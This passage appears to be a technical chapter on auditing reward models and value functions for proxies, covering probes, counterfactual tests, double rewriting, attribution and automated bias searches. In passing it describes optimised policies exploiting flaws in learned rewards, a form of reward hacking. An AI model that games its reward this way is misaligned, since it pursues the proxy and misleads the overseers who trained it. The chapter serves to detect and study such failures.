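Tables for single features miss properties that depend on several features together. Suppose a robot's inputs are a person's distance to the east and to the north, with negative numbers for west and south. Neither reading alone is enough to establish that the person is within a metre, but the two together are. A neural network can have thousands of internal features, too many to check every combination by hand.

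Auditors therefore train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the features. They keep the function fixed, run it on labelled states and record its features. They then train the probe on some of these states and measure its accuracy on the rest.

The simplest probe is a weighted sum with a threshold. It would fail on the east and north readings, because any weight that raises the result for a person half a metre to the east lowers it for a person half a metre to the west. A probe that can square its inputs would succeed. A simple probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. If only a more complicated probe succeeds, the information is present, but the function's last layer may not be able to use it, because that layer is often a weighted sum too.

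A probe's overall accuracy can be as misleading as a reward model's. A probe that uses only the walkway sensor would be right in 99.72% of the logged states and miss all eight people off the walkways. The auditor should therefore measure how many people the probe detects and how many false alarms it raises, separately on and off the walkways.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the score uses it. The earlier function split the penalty between the detector and the walkway sensor. A probe could tell perfectly from that function's inputs whether a person is present, yet the function mostly ignores a person off the walkway. To find out what the score responds to, the auditor has to change the property and measure the effect, for example with matched pairs of inputs that differ only in that property.

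Some properties are not in the input. A chatbot's reward model receives only the conversation, so if nothing in the text indicates that the user is a child, no probe of the model's inner layers will detect the user's age.

### How many states to check

If a case has probability p, the chance that n random states contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. People are off the walkways with probability 0.0008, so a random check of 500 states has about a two in three chance of missing this case entirely. On average, such a check contains one state with an empty walkway and 0.4 states with people off the walkways, so the auditor is more likely to see the case that is only a nuisance than the one that is dangerous.

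For a 95% chance of seeing at least one person off the walkways, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0008)

which is about 3,740 states. One case proves that the property and the proxy can disagree, but it says little about how the function usually scores such states. Thirty cases would give a rough estimate. If the function failed in half of them, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points.

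The auditor needs about 37,500 random states to get thirty cases on average, nearly four times the whole log. That many states gives only about an even chance of reaching thirty, and a 95% chance would take about 49,400. These figures assume that the states are independent. If the robot logs ten states a second, thirty of them may show the same person during the same three seconds, so the auditor should count separate incidents.

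Auditors therefore have to deliberately look for discordant cases. Labelling only the states off the walkways helps a little, but finding thirty cases still takes 30,000 labels. An imperfect signal that is easy to collect can help much more. Suppose a motion sensor flags 160 of the 8,000 states off the walkways, including six of the eight with a person. About one in 27 flagged states then contains a person, so finding thirty cases takes about 800 labels. But a motion sensor may miss someone who is crouching and not moving, so the auditor also needs incident reports and staged scenes.

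Simulation is often the safest place to stage bad behaviour. In their study of choices between runs, Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated runs because executing arbitrary ones on a robot would have been unsafe. A safety filter would have removed the danger, but also the bad behaviour that people needed to see and reject. Cases collected on purpose do not show how often such behaviour occurs, so bounds on the failure rate need a different kind of sample.

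### Detecting a feature that nobody listed

The checks so far only cover properties that somebody has thought of. People's behaviour can sometimes reveal one that nobody listed. If staff keep pushing a robot away from something and none of the robot's features explains why, a feature is probably missing.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this idea into a calculation. A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can consider, which here means all the possible weights on its known features. The space is misspecified if it doesn't contain what the person wants. The model assumes that

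probability of a demonstrated path ∝ e^(−β × cost of the path)

where the cost is a weighted sum of the path's features. When β is 0, all paths are equally likely, and when β is large, the person nearly always chooses a path with a low cost. The robot estimates β along with the weights. If β is low for every set of weights, no combination of known features explains the demonstration.

The researchers tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for all weights.

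The method had trouble when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well clear of the laptop, so the robot could infer with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. This correlation hid the fact that the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Other people ignored the laptop, and their paths gave a low β. Across all 12 demonstrations, confidence was fairly low, but the laptop explanation still had a slight advantage.

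The same thing would happen in the warehouse. If staff pushed the robot away whenever it came within a metre of someone, the walkway feature would explain 1,980 of the 1,988 pushes. An auditor who looked only at the overall fit would probably conclude that nothing was missing, so auditors also need to examine each poorly explained push.

Low confidence can also be a false alarm. The robot had a feature for distance from the table, but it added up the distances at every point on the path, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually. The feature therefore seemed to explain single demonstrations poorly, although the 12 demonstrations together pointed to it as the right one.

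For physical corrections during a task, Bobu and colleagues compare a person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the actual push has a squared size of 4. If the smallest push that would have been enough has a squared size of 3.5, β is 7. If that smallest push has a squared size of 0.5, β is 1, and the person was probably trying to change something else. In a further study with 12 people, this method significantly reduced errors when people corrected something for which the robot had no feature. Errors fell because the robot largely ignored those corrections, so it still didn't learn what people wanted.

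*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds the missing feature. When confidence is low, the robot asks for feature traces, in which a person moves it steadily from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot adds the feature to its set. In three tasks, the resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than rewards learned from full demonstrations.

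A feature taught this way can be a proxy too. The researchers had trouble training on joint positions and orientations together because of spurious correlations between them, so they reported results for one or the other. They also told the 12 people in their user study which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can identify a missing feature themselves. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching each feature separately before reward learning starts.

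More recent methods are designed to make the missing feature easier to identify. A single push on a robot arm usually changes several features at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only that object can explain the change. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to specify which features matter and demonstrations to show how much they matter.

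### What a short test can prove

If the feature list is complete, a short test can prove that a robot's reward is acceptable. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines a robot as exactly value aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. The paper's main theorem assumes that the human's and the robot's rewards are weighted sums of the same k features, and that the robot always chooses the best action under its own reward.

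The tester can then recover the robot's weights from at most k reward scores, by solving k equations for k unknowns. Take the warehouse function with a constant, a person detector that reads 1, and a walkway sensor that reads 3:

| State | Sum of weights | Function's score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | constant | 0 | 0 |
| Person on a walkway | constant + detector + 3 × walkway | −10 | −10 |
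| Person off the walkways | constant + detector | −1 | −10 |

The scores give a detector weight of −1 and a walkway weight of −3, but the correct weights are −10 and 0. Only the discordant state in the last row exposes the difference. Without it, the tester would have two equations for three unknowns, and the faulty function would give the correct answer to both questions.

The weights don't have to match the human's exactly, since doubling them all would not change the robot's choices. Brown and colleagues therefore check the choices. For each state, they compare every best action a under the human's reward with every worse action b. If Φ stands for the expected discounted feature totals that follow an action, the robot passes when

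robot's weights × [Φ(a) − Φ(b)] > 0

for every such pair. Any policy that is optimal for the robot is then also optimal for the human. The tester can calculate the differences once and reuse them for any robot with the same features.

Questions about preferences between routes also work. In a small grid with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for each land square and a penalty of 50 for each water square, it is enough to ask whether the robot prefers the goal to more walking and whether it prefers land to water. Watching the robot's actions can never give certainty, because a policy with some randomness may act differently next time.

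The results are weaker when the human can't write down the reward. In a driving simulator, the researchers built tests from preferences between pairs of runs. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

The proof no longer applies if a feature is missing. Without the person detector, two scores are enough to recover the original regression's weights of −0.01 and −9.89. A tester whose reward used the same two features could do no better than those weights, so the robot would pass. The test would contain no question about the person crouching between the shelves, because the route past the person and a route over empty floor have the same feature totals.

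Brown and colleagues describe shared features as their biggest assumption. They suggest that this assumption may be reasonable because robots can now detect missing features from human input, citing Bobu and colleagues. But the laptop demonstrations show that this detection can fail when a known feature accompanies the missing one, which is exactly when a tester would need it.

A tester can expose the gap by checking whether the function scores the route over empty floor higher than the route past the person, which is one of the listed safety properties. The function scores the two routes equally, whatever its weights.

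## Testing a suspected proxy by changing one thing at a time

To find out whether a score depends on a safety property or on its proxy, an auditor has to change the two separately and measure the effect of each.

The log alone can't show whether a person's presence changes the model's score. The original warehouse model can't detect people, so their presence has no effect on its score. Yet its average score is −9.86 in the logged states with a person within a metre and −0.03 in the rest. This 9.83-point gap exists only because people in the warehouse are usually on walkways.

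### Four versions of the same scene

The auditor chooses a scene and prepares four versions of it, with and without the proxy and with and without the safety property. In the warehouse, staff could put down removable floor markings and stand a dummy beside the robot, then take away one, the other or both. The robot's position, speed and surroundings stay the same. These versions form matched pairs, and their scores give two estimates of each effect:

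effect of the walkway = score with markings − score without them, once with a person present and once with nobody

effect of a person = score with a person − score with nobody, once on a walkway and once on open floor

Three functions from the earlier calculations give clearly different results.

| Function | Walkway, person | Walkway, nobody | Open floor, person | Open floor, nobody | Effect of walkway | Effect of person |
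|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only the walkway | −9.9 | −9.9 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −9.89 | 0 |
| Scores only the person | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Mixture, mostly walkway | −10 | −9 | −1 | 0 | −9 | −1 |

In each of these functions, the walkway has the same effect whether or not a person is there. Other functions combine the two features in ways that an average would hide:

| Function | Walkway, person | Walkway, nobody | Open floor, person | Open floor, nobody |
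|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | −10 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Penalty only if both are present | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty if either is present | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

For all three, the walkway and a person each have an average effect of −5, but they deduct 5, 0 and 10 points respectively for a person off the walkways. The auditor should therefore report the two estimates of each effect separately.

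The choice of starting scenes matters for the same reason. With the function that deducts the penalty only if both are present, removing people from the logged states that contain them changes the score by 9.96 points on average, because nearly all those states are on walkways. Adding people to the logged states without them changes it by 0.025 on average. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define these as separate quantities and warn that they can differ substantially. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a suspected cue in both directions, adding it to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one.

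Setting the detector's reading to 1 in software, instead of staging the scene, tests whether the score uses the detector but not whether the detector responds to a crouching person. It can also produce an input that could never occur, such as a positive detector reading with a picture of an empty aisle.

A staged change can also unintentionally change things other than the one intended. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) call this a "fat-hand" intervention in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Driving the robot from a walkway to open floor would be an example, because it also moves the robot away from the shelves.

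### Why edited text is hard to match

The same design works for a language model's reward model. Suppose the suspected proxy is length and the property that should count is correctness. In an invented example, a short correct answer scores 1.2, a long correct one 1.9, a short wrong one 0.4 and a long wrong one 1.5. Length raises the score of a correct answer by 0.7 and of a wrong one by 1.1, and the long wrong answer scores higher than the short correct one.

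Producing the four texts is the difficult part. Lengthening an answer means adding words, which bring their own content and tone. Auditors usually use a language model to do the rewriting, and it may make changes they didn't request, such as correcting spelling mistakes or tidying the layout.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much this matters for language models that answer questions. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. It changed in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

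One recommended check is to compare every edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. When Yang and colleagues used this comparison to reanalyse an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant.

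The method can still detect a strong effect. When asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed 87% of its answers after the gender was swapped, and the larger one changed 96%. A non-significant result is weaker evidence, because the reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

Counting changed answers also misses small effects. In a test on biographies, changing the subject to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, but it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

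An auditor of a reward model should record both the change in score and any reversal of preference, as *DynaCF* does. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.7 and the rejected one 0.2, a margin of 1.5. If removing the preferred answer's formatting lowers its score to 0.4, the margin shrinks by 1.3 but the preference stays the same. If its score falls to 0.1, the preference reverses. When no valid edit is available, *DynaCF* sets the sensitivity to zero, but an audit should count such a pair as untested.

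Exact edits avoid most of these problems. In the maths problems in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the suspected cue is a sentence giving an opinion, so the researchers can replace or delete it without changing anything else. When an edit requires rewriting the text, they have a second language model judge the result and then run automatic checks. One check is that the new text has 0.75 to 1.30 times as many words as the original. *VoirDire* (2026) specifies, for each type of edit, what to change, the rule for changing it, and the checks the result must pass. Such checks catch only the unwanted changes that somebody has anticipated.

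### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues correct for unwanted changes without having to list them. They rewrite a response to change the attribute, rewrite the result to change it back, and then compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. If the rewriter always corrects spelling, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the correction doesn't affect the difference between them.

They tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which no longer started with a vowel, scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a vowel effect of −2, all of it due to spelling, while comparing the two rewrites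 gives zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many mistakes the researchers added, whereas the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more.

The correction rests on two assumptions. The first is that unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the score is a sum,

score = part due to the attribute and the unchanged content + part due to the unwanted changes

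Under these assumptions, the last part has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels.

Either assumption can fail. Suppose the rewriter adds a useful example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes one whenever it shortens an answer. If the reward model gives 0.3 points for the example, the double-rewrite estimate will count those 0.3 points as an effect of length. The effects don't simply add up if, for example, the reward model penalises spelling mistakes more heavily in long answers than in short ones. The rewrites, which have no mistakes, would then give the wrong length effect for originals that do.

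Some attributes don't suit the text being rewritten. For example, the rewriter was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, and it produced a question about folding them so that they were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues had to read the rewrites to find such cases.

On several leading reward models, simply comparing responses with and without an attribute gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. The researchers suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60, so the second rewrite adds little expense.

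Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They also asked three people to judge every pair, because a feature's effect on the score is a fault only if the feature shouldn't affect it. Reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but disagreed with the majority of the human judges in only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority in more than half of pairs.

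The longer answer scored higher 60.1% of the time. With 100 questions, that is only about two standard errors above an even split, so it doesn't contradict the suggestion that earlier work exaggerated length bias. The rate also doesn't show how large the differences in score were.

### Gradient attribution

A function that takes images as input has thousands of inputs, too many to test in pairs. Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributes to a score, which helps an auditor decide what to test. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the change in the score per unit change in each input. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, and multiplying each weight by its input gives that input's contribution.

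In other functions, the gradient can be misleading. When either feature is enough for the full penalty and both are present, a small change in either has no effect. Both gradients are zero, although the two features are responsible for the whole penalty. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, here an empty floor, to the actual input:

contribution of an input = (its value − its baseline value) × average gradient along the path

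The contributions now add up to the total change in the score. But for a person on a walkway, this method gives −5 for the walkway and −5 for the person in all three functions of the second table, so it cannot distinguish the function that deducts the full penalty for a person off the walkway from the one that deducts nothing. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to test the discordant case itself.

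Michaud and colleagues found that their grid reward model scored the absence of a goal block. The true reward depends on where the goal was before the agent's move, but gradients showed that the model was sensitive mainly to pixels in the picture after the move. This suggested that its output depended on whether a goal was still visible. They confirmed this by editing the pictures, both removing the goal block and adding many more. When they added many goal blocks, the model returned a negative reward even though the agent had reached one.

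Researchers testing reward models of Atari video games blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded the change in predicted reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the ball's position mattered most. In the submarine game Seaquest, the score display mattered most. Seaquest updates its display at the moment of the reward, so the model could predict the reward just by detecting a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late to be useful. Removing the display left the Breakout model's predictions unchanged and made the Seaquest model's much noisier.

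These maps were a poor guide to the policies the rewards would produce. With the display removed, policies trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 58% as much as policies trained on the true reward. In Breakout, where the map had looked sensible, the figure was only 35%. Michaud and colleagues explain that attribution gives equal weight to every change in the score. Doubling every reward changes every score but not the best policy, while swapping the scores of the best two states may change the policy completely.

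People also tend to infer too much from the maps. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on such maps, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence. They then tested some of the claims by changing the game. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent on the map as the player. Altering that display in four ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps hardly changed. They conclude that the maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it.

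### Finding errors in a CoinRun value function

One detailed study of a value function combined attribution with direct changes to the network. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the critic's output was in effect the probability of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay. The agent failed about one level in 200.

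The researchers used integrated gradients to attribute the network's value output to a middle layer. They grouped that layer's channels into a few features and named each one after looking at the images that activated it most strongly. The features included coins, enemies moving left and buzzsaws, which kill the agent on contact. Such names can be too narrow. Every example image for one feature contained a buzzsaw, but the feature often responded to platforms without one.

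To find errors, they looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. Their measure adds up successive temporal-difference errors, with less weight on later ones:

surprise = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. A large positive or negative total means that something unexpected happened or that the critic's estimate was wrong.

In one case, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the critic mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The wall beside the shape probably contributed to the error. In another case, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the critic mistook the agent, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The picture also contained a real buzzsaw, but the attribution showed that most of the drop came from the agent. Both errors were too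 brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

This search works well for sudden errors but would miss steady ones. If a reward model never deducts the penalty for a person off the walkways and the critic never predicts that penalty, their numbers agree, so nothing looks surprising.

The attributions were sometimes strange. For example, a buzzsaw seemed to raise the value in one spot and lower it in the next. The researchers think correlated features may be the cause. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions give the same value on ordinary levels, which is also why the CoinRun critic discussed earlier could learn to value the wall instead of the coin.

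### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The researchers next tested whether the features did what their names suggested. They edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. If v is the feature's direction in the layer's activity a, the edit replaces a with

a − [(a · v) / (v · v)] × v

which removes the part of the activity along v and leaves the rest. They made a separate edit for enemies moving left and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels that the agent failed for each reason.

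| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. This is much stronger evidence than the attribution, because a general loss of ability would have increased the other failures too. The edit for left-moving enemies also increased failures from right-moving ones, but this may be because enemies can change direction.

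The last row shows how often the agent fails when it can't see buzzsaws at all. The edit produced only about 39% of the resulting increase in failures, so the network must have at least one other way of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit on more features raised this to about 50% before it began to damage other abilities.

An auditor who removes a suspected proxy from inside a network could make the opposite mistake. Suppose a reward model detects walkways from both the floor sensor and yellow lines in the camera image. Removing the sensor's feature might barely change the score, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the score doesn't depend on walkways. Changing the floor itself would affect both signals.

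### Varied training and readable features

The features in this network were unusually easy to name. The researchers suspected this was because the game generates a new layout for every level, so the agent couldn't memorise levels and had to recognise objects. Their diversity hypothesis is that readable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough at the same level of detail. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not how they look, and the readable features were for objects.

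They tested this by training agents on fixed sets of levels that varied in size. For each size, two researchers rated the features of two agents, and the table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each one, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

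The researchers describe the hypothesis as highly unproven. The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater found 52.5% of the features readable and the other found 8.75%. Raters didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on but could sometimes guess from the value graphs. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have biased the result. Varied data may be necessary for readable features but not sufficient, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

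If the hypothesis is right, narrowly trained functions are harder to audit. A log in which staff nearly always keep to the walkways makes proxy use more likely, and it may also make the resulting features harder to interpret.

### Which evidence to trust

A controlled change to the input is the best evidence of whether a score depends on a property, because it includes every route through the function. An internal edit is the next best. It can show that a particular feature affects the score, but a small effect may only mean that there is another route, and a large effect may come from damage to something else. Attribution is the weakest evidence, but it is a quick way to find candidates, as are sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's internal activity into a few active features) and automatic searches for biases.

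The methods are most useful together. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), for example, uses integrated gradients to rank internal changes, then removes them one at a time and reruns the later layers to measure the real effect of each. If the ranking doesn't match the measured effects, the auditor should rely on the measurements.

The results of even a careful test on ordinary inputs may not hold for optimised ones. Suppose the reward function for the reaching arm that learned to spin adds 0.005 points for each unit of joint speed. A matched pair that differs by 10 units would show an effect of 0.05 points, which most auditors would ignore, but a policy that reaches 2,000 units would gain 10 points. Similarly, the coin-like shape in CoinRun appeared by chance and raised the critic's value estimate for one step, but if an agent could choose its surroundings,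 training against that critic might lead it to seek out such shapes. The auditor therefore has to repeat the four-way test on states that the optimised policy visits, and again whenever further training changes which states it visits.

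## Finding proxies that nobody has listed

The four-way test can only check a feature that the auditor has already thought of. An auditor who suspects length can lengthen an answer and measure the effect, but a reward model may also respond to features that nobody has considered. For language models, auditors now use automated searches to find these features. They prompt another language model to explain why one response outscored another, search preference data for simple patterns, or examine the features inside the reward model. These searches also turn up many patterns that don't affect the score, so auditors need to test each candidate.

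### Explaining why one response scored higher

*RewardExplainer* trains a small language model to explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. Given a prompt and the two responses, the small model lists behaviours that might account for the gap, such as restating an equation before solving it.

The training had two stages. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote explanations for 4,825 pairs, and the small model learned to imitate them. In the second, the small model proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers tested these by editing the responses. An explanation passed if adding the behaviour it described to the lower-scored response raised that response's score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scored response lowered its score. Further training made the small model more likely to produce explanations like those that had passed.

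The researchers tested the method on 300 new pairs with three explanations each, using three reward models and three sizes of explainer. Between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed in both directions. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35–38% of the time without special training, so the feedback helped only a little. Explanations from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed 19–23% of the time.

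A pass is weak evidence because only the direction of the change counts. An edit that moved the score at random would pass each test half the time and both about a quarter of the time. The edits can also change more than the behaviour in question. For a prompt asking why cattle can fly, the proposed explanation was that the better response answered directly before giving context. Starting the other response with "No—cattle cannot fly" raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But that response also contained a confused remark about cattle having wings, so the new sentence made it more accurate as well as more direct.

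To look for biases in an open reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers generated explanations for 50 pairs. They kept those that passed both edits and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human judgement. The second condition matters because many of a reward model's preferences are good ones, such as a preference for explaining a procedure in order. A language model then merged and filtered the remaining explanations, which left six candidate biases:

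- padding that adds little content
- formal or technical wording
- repeating the user's own context
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer look more credible

These are more specific than "length" or "confidence", so an auditor can test them with smaller edits.

The researchers also retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response showed one of these behaviours. Its accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data, so knowing the biases added only about 2.5 points. For a second reward model, Skywork, the advantage was 0.4 points.

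A sample of 50 pairs can easily miss a rare proxy. If a proxy affects one pair in a hundred, there is about a 61% chance that it affects none of the 50. The search also starts from differences in score, so it is poorly suited to finding a property that the reward model ignores. For example, the warehouse model's missing penalty for a person off the walkways produces no difference in score to explain.

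### Searching the data for simple patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start from the data instead of the scores. They developed their method on text classifiers, mainly ones that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave GPT-4o 5,000 examples without the correct labels, in batches of 40, and asked it for up to five superficial patterns per batch.

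GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". A computer can then run every pattern on every example without further judgement by a language model. The table shows how many patterns remained after each step.

| Step | Patterns remaining |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o proposes patterns | 625 |
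| Remove duplicate descriptions | 395 |
| Check and repair the code | 301 |
| Remove similar patterns that match mostly the same examples | 172 |
| Test the association with the labels and select the best | 10 |
| Confirm that BERT uses the pattern | 9 |
| Confirm that RoBERTa uses the pattern | 6 |

The researchers chose to keep ten patterns, so that number doesn't show how many passed the statistical tests. They measured each association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no association. For example, if 60% of the pairs with a negative word are contradictions and 30% of the other pairs are, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 3.5.

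The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on this task. To test whether the models used the patterns, the researchers first looked at discordant cases, in which a pattern was present but its usual label was wrong. All ten patterns passed this check because both models still predicted the usual label too often. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the result. The researchers counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it significantly lowered the model's probability for the usual label, by at least 3 percentage points on average.

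Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. The pattern with the strongest association, an odds ratio of 10, was not confirmed in either model. It matches pairs with a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some confirmed patterns, but only 27 usable pairs were available. The researchers calculated that a test of that size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time, so an auditor shouldn't treat the pattern as cleared.

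Film reviews gave a clearer example of a pattern in the data that the model didn't rely on. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" strongly predicted whether a review was positive, with an average odds ratio of about 5. The researchers could test 13 of these patterns on BERT and confirmed none. When a rewrite expressed the same opinion in other words, BERT's prediction hardly changed.

The confirmed effects may still be overestimated. When several patterns occurred in the same example, GPT-4o removed them together, so each measured effect is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 rewrites kept the correct label.

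The method can only find features that a line of code can express, such as a word count, so it can't find a condescending tone or a misleading omission. A dataset of toxic comments provides a rough measure of what the search misses, because its creators had already listed eight identity groups whose mention might be spuriously linked to toxicity. Without using that list, the search found patterns for six of the eight groups, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words that predict toxicity found none of the eight, only insults.

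### Chance findings and missed effects

The 172 patterns and three labels give 516 possible associations. If none of them were real and the auditor accepted every result with a p-value below 0.05, about 26 would pass by chance.

The standard correction, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p-value at rank k ≤ (k / 516) × 0.05

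It accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. A result would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass on its own. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted results will be false. In Ravuru and Srivastava's search, the largest p-value that passed was about 0.004.

They also held back 30% of the examples and tested each surviving pattern on them. Of 26 chance findings, only about one would pass a second test at the 5% level. This check relies on the held-out examples being independent of the rest. In one set of preference data, mentioning a Harry Potter house predicted the preferred answer with an odds ratio of 3.6, which the researchers attribute to the topic of particular questions. If answers to one question appear in both parts of the data, a pattern specific to that question can pass both tests. An auditor should therefore keep all examples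 that share a prompt in the same part.

Explanations need the same precautions. If an explainer proposed three useless explanations for each of 50 pairs, about 38 of the 150 would pass both edits by luck. The auditor should therefore test each candidate bias again, for example by adding the suspected behaviour to 100 new responses. If the behaviour has no effect, the score will rise in about 50 of them. For a single candidate, 60 or more rises would be fairly convincing, since this happens by chance less than 3% of the time. With six candidates, the auditor should require at least 63 rises, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. As in the paired tests, a set of paraphrases without the behaviour is a safer comparison than the assumed 50.

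Confirmation tests can also miss real effects. Researchers reported in 2026 that reward models neutral to a keyword in paired tests still favoured responses containing it when picking the best of many. This can happen when the keyword raises some scores and lowers others. Suppose it adds 1 point to half of the responses containing it and subtracts 1 point from the other half. Its average effect is zero, but the highest-scoring of many otherwise equal responses will almost certainly contain it. An auditor should therefore also count how often a feature appears in the responses picked as best.

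### Refusal wording as a proxy for harmlessness

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first part of their search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. The search found 195 significant patterns in the Ties subset, 163 in Focus, 61 in Safety, 4 in maths and 3 in factuality. It found none among 95 candidates in the sixth subset, which covers following precise instructions, possibly because no line of code could express what mattered there.

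The strongest pattern in the safety subset had an odds ratio of 161. In the paper's main text, this figure is for apologetic refusals, but in its detailed list it is for the narrower pattern of a refusal phrase in response to a prompt about personal information. Apologetic language alone had an odds ratio of 25.5, which is still very high.

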